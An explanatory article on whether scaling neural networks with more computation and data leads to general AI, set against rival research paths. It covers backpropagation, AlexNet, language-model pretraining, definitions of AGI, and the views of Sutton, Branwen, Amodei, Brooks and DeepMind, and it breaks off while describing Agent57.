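# Scaling deep learning versus other research paths to general AI

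## What deep learning is, and what it means to bet on scale

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The program is a neural network, which consists of many simple units, arranged in layers, that pass numbers along connections of adjustable strength. "Deep" means that there are many layers. Starting in the 2010s, a few researchers bet that training such networks with more and more computation and data would lead to general intelligence, loosely the ability to learn and do most intellectual tasks that people can. Most of the field expected progress to depend on other ideas. Some of the doubters have since changed their minds. Others still think something essential is missing but disagree about what.

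### How a neural network learns

The smallest possible network has one connection. Such a network could predict taxi fares by multiplying the length of a ride by an adjustable number, w. Suppose w starts at 1 and the first example is a ride of 2 kilometers that cost 6 euros. The network predicts 2 euros, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the squared error as w changes, which is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so a larger w means a smaller error, and the training program raises w by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. With w at 1.8, the prediction for the same ride is 3.60 euros and the squared error is 5.76. One more step brings w to 2.28 and the squared error to about 2.1. After enough steps, w settles near 3, the price per kilometer, without a programmer having entered that value.

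Real networks repeat this procedure with millions or billions of adjustable numbers at once. Two things make this possible. First, each unit applies a simple nonlinear function to its input, commonly one that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without such a function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Second, an algorithm called backpropagation works backward from the error through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to it. In *Deep Learning for AI*, the lecture that followed their Turing Award, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton called it very surprising that such a simple method works so well with large training sets and huge amounts of computation.

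Four quantities recur in arguments about scale, and CeSIA's *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety center, defines them much as follows. Parameters are the adjustable numbers, like w. Dataset size is the amount of material the network trains on. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, so it depends on how long the chips run as well as how many there are. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces, like the squared error above. A larger network needs more operations for each example, and more examples need more steps, so both increase training compute.

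### From a minority pursuit to AlexNet

In 2010 neural networks were an old idea with a poor reputation. Bengio and colleagues describe two traditions in AI. Researchers in the logic-inspired tradition saw step-by-step reasoning as the essence of intelligence and wrote rules by hand for manipulating symbols. Those in the brain-inspired tradition wanted machines to learn their own internal representations from data. Backpropagation raised high hopes for the brain-inspired approach in the 1980s, but networks with many layers proved very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that the task was too difficult. Communications of the ACM, introducing an interview with the three laureates, wrote that the field had once treated their networks with "skepticism (if not outright derision)". Gwern Branwen (2020), in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, estimated that the true believers in 2010 would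 have filled one moderate-sized conference room, and that three of them were founding DeepMind in London.

The first sign of change came in speech recognition. In 2009 two graduate students used graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel) to train a deep network that slightly beat the best existing system on a standard speech test. By 2012 Google was using a production version in voice search on Android phones.

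Computer vision held out longer. Around 2012 a leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), tell that story in a prologue they added when the paper was reprinted. The paper describes the network now known as AlexNet, which they entered in that year's ImageNet contest. Contestants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the true label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's entry was wrong 15.3% of the time. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features, was wrong 26.2% of the time. (The winning figure averaged the predictions of seven networks. One network alone got 18.2%, still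 far ahead.)

The network was tiny by later standards. It had 60 million parameters in eight layers. Training took five to six days on two consumer GPUs and went through a set of 1.2 million labeled photographs about 90 times. Branwen estimates the whole machine cost perhaps $1,500.

Krizhevsky and colleagues gave reasons to credit both scale and new ideas for winning the contest. They expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and they called the labeled dataset, built by Fei-Fei Li and collaborators, the essential missing ingredient. They also reported several tricks without which the large network would have failed or taken too long to train. With the bend described above, a smaller test network reached a given training error six times faster than with the older kind of unit. Randomly switching off half the units in some layers during training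 kept the network from merely memorizing its examples, as did shifting and mirroring the photographs. Still, Bengio and colleagues judge that AlexNet was basically the kind of network LeCun's group had been developing for many years.

Vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two. By 2015 the error had fallen by a further factor of three, thanks to better hardware, more layers and many technical advances. Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded that "with enough computation and enough data, learning beats programming", at least for complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues. This is a much narrower claim than one about general intelligence. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" extended it to seventy years of AI research.

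### How a language model is pretrained

Training AlexNet required people to label more than a million photographs, and each label carried little information, at most about 10 bits, because it picked one of 1,000 categories. A model that learns to predict the next word of a text needs no labels. The text already contains the correct answer, so anything people have written can be used for training.

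In pretraining, a program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits. Backpropagation then adjusts the parameters, and the process repeats over billions of tokens.

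Branwen roughly describes what a network learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character of English. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter and the space are brings the loss to around 5, and learning which words exist, along with punctuation and plurals, brings it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words ("Jefferson" makes "Washington" likelier) takes it below 3. At about 2 bits sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 the output sounds human for a few sentences at a time. People given the same task reach about 0.7. The later gains are numerically small. A model that always matches "she" to a woman's name beats one that picks pronouns at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the difference at once.

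GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations, and cost an estimated $5 million. Although it was trained only to predict text, it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Developers now add further stages after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn reward more likely. They also let a finished model use extra computation, known as test-time compute, on a hard question.

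### What counts as general intelligence

Researchers can agree on a model's loss and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, because they define general intelligence differently.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to something employers can observe. But it doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it makes "most", and a system could meet the definition while lacking some ordinary human ability that employers don't pay for. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's mission without including the definition.

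Other definitions focus on the breadth of human cognition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, weighted them equally, and adapted human tests to machines. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. These totals are out of date, but the results still show how uneven a model's abilities can be, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also list ten faculties, including attention, metacognition and social cognition. They propose comparing a system's performance on each faculty with the range of scores from a representative sample of adults,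 so that a high score on one faculty cannot hide a low score on another. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. By October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

The breadth of human abilities is a debatable standard for general AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that "cognitive tasks" seem to leave out physical ones such as walking. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does not specify whether a system may wait for someone to prompt it.

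Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. On this view, skill by itself proves little, since a developer can produce it with unlimited training data. The definition therefore bears directly on scaling, which uses data to produce a great deal of skill.

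The choice of definition mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had named a definition or a test. The evidence was strong even by a standard close to Chollet's. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when the software kept the model's reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

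Others dispute the line from both sides. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models. He considers them general, though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies in effect that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. More test scores would not settle this disagreement, because Bach objects to how the models learned, while Agüera y Arcas cares about the range of things they can do.

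### Scaling law, scaling hypothesis, scaling bet

People often say "scaling works" and mean one of three quite different things.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of data and compute used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to the losses of a series of models that vary in these quantities, then use it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it. The formula predicts only loss, not what the model will be able to do. Branwen, who is very enthusiastic about these curves, projected the loss of a hypothetical successor to GPT-3 but wrote "I don't know" about what new capabilities the improvement would bring.

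The scaling hypothesis is a claim about intelligence that has a strong and a weak form. The strong form holds that once an architecture keeps improving with size, making it larger and training it on more data is enough to produce ever more sophisticated behavior. The weak form holds that scale is necessary but that several key algorithms must still be found. Versions of the weak form differ in how much they require. Branwen had in mind DeepMind's plan, as it looked to an outsider in 2020, to invent the equivalents of brain modules one by one. CeSIA's version requires only incremental improvements that make better use of scale, so it differs little from the strong form.

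The scaling bet is a decision about where to put people and money. In 2020, Branwen described OpenAI as making "a startup-like bet" that the strong hypothesis was true. The reasoning was partly strategic, since OpenAI had neither DeepMind's headcount nor Google's money, could not have won by DeepMind's methods, and so had little to lose by being wrong. DeepMind had secure funding and did not need to stake everything on one idea. So a laboratory can bet on the hypothesis without being certain of it, or find it plausible and decline to bet. In April 2026, OpenAI was still buying what Altman called "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", though he explained the purchases by a belief in universal prosperity.

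Evidence for one of the three may not support the others. Loss could keep falling as a scaling law predicts while models still fail at something essential to general intelligence. Even if the strong hypothesis is true, a company that bet on it could go bankrupt if its bills came due before the revenue arrived. A company could also profit from selling models that never become generally intelligent.

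The table gives four answers to what today's methods lack, but the categories overlap. CeSIA counts the research plans that LeCun and Sutton published in 2022 as possible support for the weak scaling hypothesis, although both plans center on learning from the world. It also quotes DeepMind's safety team as writing in 2022 that AGI needed "not many more fundamental innovations", which is close to the strong form of the hypothesis. In 2026, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* reported that DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome.

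| Position | Prominent holders | What they think is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple networks and enough computation will do | Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both at OpenAI in 2020 | Mainly more computation and data |
| Scale is needed, but key algorithms are still missing | Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind | Methods for particular faculties, such as long-term memory and exploration |
| Knowledge and reasoning need built-in structure | François Chollet; researchers in the logic-inspired tradition | A way to work out new solutions from first principles instead of recombining learned patterns |
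| Intelligence must be learned from the world and not from text | Yann LeCun; Richard Sutton | For LeCun, a model of the world learned by observation; for Sutton, continual learning from an agent's own experience |

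## The view that simple networks and enough computation will do

Before Sutskever and Amodei, the roboticist Hans Moravec also thought that AI mainly lacked computation. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI research had stalled for thirty years because the computers researchers could afford had stopped getting faster.

### Moravec's forecast

From 1960 to 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, yet a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), which Moravec estimated was barely enough to match an insect. In the 1950s the few AI centers had used some of the largest computers in existence. Then funding shrank, the number of research groups grew, and each group bought a cheaper machine, so falling prices only made up for smaller budgets. After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled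 every year, reaching 500 MIPS in 1998, and programs began to read print, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country.

To estimate how much computing power a humanlike machine would need, Moravec started with the retina, which detects edges and movement, as robot vision programs do. Those programs took about 100 instructions per detection. The retina makes about a million detections ten times a second, so a computer that replaced it would need 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. He checked this against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. That is about a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov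 could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec gave no separate evidence for that fraction, so the check is weak.

Moravec based his dates on the price of computers. The largest supercomputers of 1998 already came within a factor of a hundred of the estimate, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one to imitate a single human. AI would have to wait until a machine with the power of a brain cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, already under water, and chess and theorem proving in the foothills. He expected the water to cover the peaks, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, by about the middle of the 21st century.

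In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen counts Moravec's forecast as a success because deep learning took off once a graduate student could afford the hardware. But large spending came sooner than Moravec expected. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on GPT-3 before $1,000 could buy a computer that matched the brain by his estimate. If one arithmetic operation counts as one instruction, training GPT-3 took about as much computation as that computer would perform in a century. GPT-3 still fell far short of a person, so computation on that scale was not enough by itself.

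### The bitter lesson

Moravec largely assumed that good programs would arrive along with the hardware. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, tried to say which programs those would be. He observed that most researchers work as if computing power were fixed, in which case the way to improve a program is to add human knowledge to it. But computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Hand-built knowledge doesn't grow with the hardware, and it complicates a program, which makes general methods harder to apply.

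He drew the lesson from four fields. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Go researchers had also long tried to avoid search by using human knowledge, but the programs that won twenty years later combined search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, some entrants in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, programmed in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that did much more computation. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more data. In vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes, but they have since abandoned them.

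Sutton's claim is about two kinds of method, search and learning, that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. Search means working through possible moves or solutions. He did not expect other programs to benefit much from a faster machine. He thought researchers should build in methods for discovering knowledge but not the knowledge itself, because the contents of minds, such as ideas about space and objects, are endlessly complex. He noted that vision networks still contain some structure that people chose, notably convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image.

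Chess, the first of Sutton's four cases, supports his argument less clearly than he suggested. The physicist Michael Nielsen notes that Deep Blue judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge and some from studying games that its predecessors had lost. One rule, about how much a rook is worth behind a pawn that can capture, was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expertise. He also guesses that the later program AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself and had no hand-designed features, would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the hardware of 1997. So Sutton was right about chess, but the 1997 match was too early to prove it, and a researcher who had followed his advice at the time might have waited twenty years to win.

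Nielsen also objects to how Sutton chose his cases. Nobody trains a neural network to serve as a pocket calculator, and in factoring large numbers, better algorithms devised by people have brought greater gains than faster chips. If these don't count as AI problems, then "AI problem" comes close to meaning a problem that hand-written rules handle badly. Nielsen quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, who thinks the lesson applies mostly where human knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics. That still includes many tasks, such as recognizing faces and writing letters, which people do without being able to state the rules they follow.

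### How predicting text could require understanding

Sutton recommended learning but did not specify what a machine should learn from, and Branwen proposed text. People's writing implicitly relies on logic, cause and effect, and facts about the world, so he argued that a program that keeps getting better at predicting it must eventually learn these too.

The levels of loss a network passes through are easier to picture as numbers of choices. A model with a loss of *n* bits per character is as uncertain as if it were picking among 2ⁿ equally likely characters.

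| Loss, in bits per character | Equivalent number of choices | What the model's output is like |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | Random characters |
| About 5 | 32 | Plausible letter frequencies, but no words |
| 3 to 4 | 8 to 16 | Correctly spelled words in meaningless order |
| Just under 3 | Just under 8 | Related words near one another |
| About 2 | 4 | Sentences that make sense, with jarring errors |
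| 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | A few human-sounding sentences, then contradictions |
| About 0.7 (people) | 1.6 | Human writing |

A network learns the most frequent patterns first. Every character gives evidence about letter frequencies, so the network learns those almost at once. Words take longer because each one is rarer and there are many thousands of them. Associations between words come next. At a loss of about 2 bits per character, word order starts to matter, since "Jefferson was President after Washington" uses the same words as the false version with the names swapped. Programs that only count short sequences begin to fall behind at this point because they can't keep track of an open parenthesis or quotation mark.

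Branwen offered the figures as illustrations, based on watching small networks that predict one character at a time. The figures also vary with the text being predicted. The same essay cites a 1996 program that only counted character sequences and reached 1.46 bits, a level at which, according to the table, sentences should sound human. The argument depends more on the order of the stages than on the exact values.

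The view also depends on small differences in loss reflecting large differences in understanding. Branwen's pronoun example uses the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." Suppose one model gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each, while a second gives "she" a probability of one. At the letter *s*, the first model's loss is 1 bit and the second's is zero. Their losses on the other 72 characters are the same. Averaged over all 73 characters, the difference is 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character. It would be smaller over ordinary text, because many sentences contain no such pronoun.

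Errors of reasoning raise a model's loss even less. A model's story may describe someone as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead. If the model makes one such one-bit mistake every 10,000 characters, or about 1,700 words, its loss rises by only 0.0001 bits per character. Branwen concludes that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable. To eliminate them, a model has to get right that water in a freezer does not melt, or what each of a dozen schemers at a dinner believes about the others. He compares this to human lives, in which almost everyone walks down stairs and picks up mugs equally well, but one bad decision out of millions can put a person in jail. A model that predicted every text as well as people do could take over any writing job, and Branwen asks in what sense such a model would fail to understand.

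This last step assumes that the model matches people on every kind of text. But training lowers the average loss, and a model could match the human average without meeting that condition. It might be better than people at recalling names, dates and quotations, and worse by the same amount on passages that require reasoning. A loss of 0.7 would then prove much less than Branwen suggests.

### Why a larger network might memorize less

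Large networks often generalize better than small ones, even though a network with billions of parameters has room to store a great many of its examples word for word. In Branwen's account, a big network contains a vast number of smaller sub-models, and its output is something like their average. Sub-models that have fit accidental patterns in the data tend to cancel one another out, which leaves a preference for simple solutions.

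Memorizing sub-models still have an early advantage because they are the easiest to learn, and they prevail if the data are narrow or the training is short. Addition shows how more data can change this. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a network could store all their sums in a table. For numbers up to 999 there are a million pairs, and for numbers up to 99,999 there are 10 billion. The method children learn, adding column by column and carrying, hardly changes as the numbers get longer. Branwen guesses that a general procedure takes up about as much of a network as a table with tens of thousands of entries. If that is right, a table is good enough for two-digit sums, but a network trained on enough three-digit sums does better by learning to add.

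The same pressure can apply across tasks. A model that meets thousands of slightly different tasks can't learn each one separately, so it may learn a procedure for picking up a new task from a few examples, which researchers call meta-learning. This would explain why GPT-3 could do tasks from examples in its prompt although nobody had trained it for that. Experiments with video games fit this account. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of the game CoinRun learned them one by one and got worse at other levels, but with thousands of levels, they began to solve ones they had never seen. Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind said "You can't stop it" of meta-learning, which his group found emerging in its own agents whichever architecture it used.

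If this is right, strong networks differ from weak ones mainly in size, much as human brains look like enlarged versions of other primates' brains. But Branwen put the account together from several competing theories and called the question heavily debated. The CoinRun result shows that varied data can push a network from memorizing to generalizing, but not that every useful ability will appear this way.

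### Conviction and the "big blob of compute"

Few people acted on the case for scale. In remarks that Branwen quotes, Sutskever said that the ideas behind deep learning already existed, but that the field lacked labeled data, computation and the conviction that putting them all together would work. Conviction mattered because small experiments can mislead. A problem that a small network can't solve may be easy for a large one, so a researcher who tries a small network first will often give up. For example, Wojciech Zaremba, who worked at OpenAI, recalled people saying that existing reinforcement learning had no chance at the video game Dota 2, and some at OpenAI had wondered whether the method was a dead end. Existing methods worked extremely well at sufficient scale. But a supporter with this conviction can excuse any failure by saying that the network was still too small.

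Amodei came to the same view through experiments. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that his first job in AI, at the Chinese company Baidu, was to build the best speech recognizer he could. As he added layers and data and trained for longer, the results improved in a very regular way. At first he assumed that this was peculiar to speech. Then Sutskever told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that training succeeds once people remove the obstacles to it. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in the video game Dota and in robotics, where many people thought scaling had failed but he thought there was too little data.

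He described the idea in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017 and had shown to only a few people. In 2023 he said the memo listed seven factors that matter, but he could remember only six. The four core factors were the size of the model and the computation behind it, the quantity of data, the quality of data, and a training objective rich enough to reward the right things. The fifth was symmetries, meaning that the architecture must suit the structure of the data, as convolution suits images in which an object can appear anywhere. The sixth was conditioning, which keeps the calculations numerically stable during training.

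Amodei's second account, given to Patel in *Dario Amodei* in February 2026, differs somewhat. It lists computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items about numerical stability. It omits symmetries, the earlier list's only item about fitting the architecture to the problem. Whether architecture matters is the point in dispute between the scaling hypothesis and its critics. Amodei had not published the memo when he first described it, so outsiders had to rely on his memory of it. In both versions, clever new methods matter little compared with a handful of basic ingredients.

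Amodei gave the hypothesis even odds in 2019. In 2026 he said that he still held it and saw the same regular gains in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. He put the chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Sutskever has become less confident in scaling. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he thinks the age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025 and that research matters more again. He expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do.

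### Possible in principle and impossible in practice

Branwen had known the pretraining argument for years without believing it. He found its logic impeccable but thought it too much like a magic trick, because many methods solve AI in theory. One is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No physical computer could run it. Pretraining might also have been impossible in practice. It might have needed more text than exists to pick up the faint signal from logical reasoning, or networks 100 orders of magnitude larger. Or the networks might have kept absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason.

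No argument from first principles rules these possibilities out. Branwen changed his mind because GPT-3's loss fell about as much as smaller models had led OpenAI to expect, and because the model could learn tasks from its prompt. This made it possible to estimate roughly how much it would cost to match people at prediction. He calculated, in what he called an irresponsible extrapolation, that it would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute. That would have cost on the order of $10 trillion in 2020, or about $1 billion by 2038 if costs kept halving every 16 months. The estimate assumes that GPT-3's loss was twice a person's, which nobody had measured properly. Even so, a project that costs trillions is far more feasible than one that needs a computer larger than the universe. Branwen quotes the physicist Edward Teller's story that Niels Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could make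 an atomic bomb without turning the whole country into a factory, and later told Teller at Los Alamos that the Americans had done so.

In 2023, Amodei gave a more exact version of one of Branwen's worries. Asked by Patel what would explain a failure of scaling, he said he would suspect the training objective. High-level programming may depend on a few rare tokens, while most of the loss comes from common ones, so the training signal from the rare tokens could be too weak. Branwen's own arithmetic gives a reason to doubt his view here. If a crucial ability reduces the loss by only 0.0001 bits per character, a model gains very little by learning it and may use its capacity for something else. Amodei did not expect this to happen. If it did, he would turn to reinforcement learning, where developers can reward the ability directly but have to design the reward.

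### Where the human ingenuity went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that deep learning still depends on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed convolution so that a network that learns to recognize a cat on the left of a picture can also recognize one on the right. Learning this from examples would take many times more computation. People also choose the architecture for each problem, run the training and assemble the data. Networks make odd mistakes when people build in too little knowledge. One meant for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, which no person would do, because stop signs are red. Brooks counts labeling more pictures to fix such mistakes as another way of putting in human knowledge.

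Language models need no labels for pretraining, which weakens the last point, but people wrote all the text they train on. Anna Rogers (2026) quotes Sutton making a similar point in September 2025, that language models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

The two sides disagree about the facts on architecture. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) argues that most advances came from new structures that could make use of more computation. A plain 1990s-style layered network could not classify the ImageNet photographs however much computation it got. Basic recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, did far worse at language than transformers, the architecture behind GPT-3. Branwen thinks that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, with more computation, and that transformers mainly reduce the amount needed.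 Amodei's position lies between these. He told Patel that older recurrent networks were cut off from the distant past of a text, so no amount of computation could flow where it was needed. He thinks a good architecture removes an obstruction but adds no intelligence of its own.

Calling the transformer a new idea rather than the removal of an obstacle makes little practical difference, because somebody had to find it either way. Branwen's strong hypothesis allows for this, since it applies only once researchers have a scalable architecture, so Brooks's objection doesn't refute it. It remains unclear whether today's networks contain other obstacles that nobody has noticed. In 2023 Amodei thought that another invention as important as the transformer was possible, but that it would speed up progress only a little because progress was already so fast.

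Brooks also thought the approach would become too expensive, because chips were improving more slowly and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. Nielsen agreed that Moore's law would weaken, but expected computation to keep growing for decades through specialized chips and organizations willing to pay many millions of dollars for a training run. Organizations have so far been willing to spend that much, as Nielsen expected.

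Brooks also argued that networks must be missing something, because a person may need only a handful of examples to learn something for which a network needs millions. Amodei partly concedes this. In 2023 he estimated that a person hears or reads hundreds of millions of words by age 18, while models trained on hundreds of billions or trillions, and he called the gap a real puzzle. In 2026 he suggested to Patel that pretraining resembles evolution as much as it resembles childhood, because a baby's brain comes with a great deal of inherited structure, whereas a network starts from random numbers. Once trained, a model can also learn quickly from material in its prompt. The comparison with evolution weakens Brooks's objection, but it doesn't explain how people learn so much from so little data.

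### Whether human text sets a ceiling

A model that learns to predict human writing would seem to learn to write like people, mistakes included. If so, scaling up pretraining might bring models close to human ability but no further.

But predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone who writes down the product of two ten-digit numbers has probably used a calculator, but a model that predicts the digits has to work them out. Similarly, scientists measure a result before they report it, but a model that reads only the description of their experiment must infer the result, and to do so reliably it would have to understand the subject better than they did beforehand. A model can therefore go below the human score of 0.7 bits, and each further gain may require abilities that people lack. As modest examples, Amodei told Patel in 2023 that models could already read and write Base64, a code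 that turns computer files into strings of letters and digits, and were close to superhuman at tasks such as writing a page without the letter *e*.

A model that can predict an expert's answer won't necessarily give one. If a text looks like the work of a confused student, the best prediction is a confused continuation. Developers have to draw out better answers through prompting or further training.

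They can also change the objective. AlphaZero became better at Go than any person without studying human games, because it learned from winning and losing against itself. Sutton's lesson and Amodei's memo both require an objective that keeps rewarding improvement, but neither requires the data to be text. Such an objective is easiest to supply where a program can check the answer, as in games, mathematics and much of coding. Amodei told Patel that his remaining doubt about the long run concerned work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He was almost certain that models would learn to do this work too, because he already saw skills carry over from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't.

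## The view that scale is needed but key algorithms are still missing

In the 2010s, most researchers who thought about general AI held some version of the weak scaling hypothesis. They thought people would still have to invent algorithms for things like memory, planning and exploration, and that each algorithm would need a lot of computation.

The view was respectable partly because researchers need a method to scale. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes how easy it was, even in 2015, to look at the flaws of existing systems and imagine that they would never go away. A network that learned a second task tended to forget the first. Game-playing agents mostly reacted to the screen without planning ahead, and they needed far more practice than a person. The brain also seemed to be evidence against using a single uniform network, since it has distinct systems for memory, language and self-control.

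Differences between people suggest that ability depends on more than brain size. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* notes that human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two. If ability rose with size as slowly as scaling laws imply, people should have nearly equal ability, yet some advance science while others struggle with simple puzzles. The essay leans toward two explanations that don't require less able people to lack an algorithm. Harmful mutations may make neural signals noisier, and near the human level a tiny fall in loss may make many more tasks solvable.

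### The brain as a guide

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built a research program around this view. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues explained why in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The number of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast, very few of them work, and the brain is the only proof that any do. Studying the brain can suggest new algorithms. It can also help researchers decide which existing ones deserve more effort, because an algorithm that performs poorly in a machine but is central to the brain is probably worth fixing.

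Experience replay is an example. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Successive moments in a game are so similar that learning from them in order makes training unstable, so DQN stored past moments and learned from them later. The idea came from a theory that the mammalian hippocampus records an event after one exposure and replays it during sleep or rest, so that the neocortex can absorb it gradually. Hassabis and colleagues called DQN's store "a very primitive hippocampus". Hassabis expected an extended version of the theory to keep guiding the search for AGI, according to Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence*.

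DeepMind also borrowed an idea from the brain to help neural networks remember earlier tasks. When an animal learns a task, some of its synapses grow and then become harder to change. DeepMind's method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each connection in a network matters to the first task. While the network learns a second task, a penalty pulls each connection back toward its old value, with a stronger pull on the connections that matter more.

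DeepMind modeled its differentiable neural computer on a psychological theory of working memory, in which a central controller is separate from the stores it uses. The controller was a neural network that could read and write a table of numbers. The system learned to find the shortest route through a structure like a subway map, a kind of problem that some critics had thought only symbolic AI could solve.

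The 2017 paper also listed abilities that machines still lacked. They did not have an infant's grasp of objects, space and number, and they were poor at learning a concept from a handful of examples, applying a skill in an unfamiliar domain, and planning by imagining what might happen. Hassabis and colleagues wanted machines to learn their internal models of the world from experience, without strong assumptions built in by hand. They shared Sutton's dislike of hand-built knowledge, but they thought people would have to discover more learning methods.

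### Agent57

By 2019 DeepMind's best agents beat a human baseline on 51 or 52 of the 57 Atari games in a standard test, often by huge margins. On the other games they often learned almost nothing. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) described the first agent to beat the baseline on all 57.

In the hardest games, rewards are rare or delayed. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of actions to earn its first reward, so it has to explore without any sign of success. In Skiing, the agent receives its reward only at the end of the run, which makes it hard to learn that missing a gate near the top added five seconds to its time.

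Agent57 extended an earlier agent, Never Give Up, whose training adds a bonus for novelty:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

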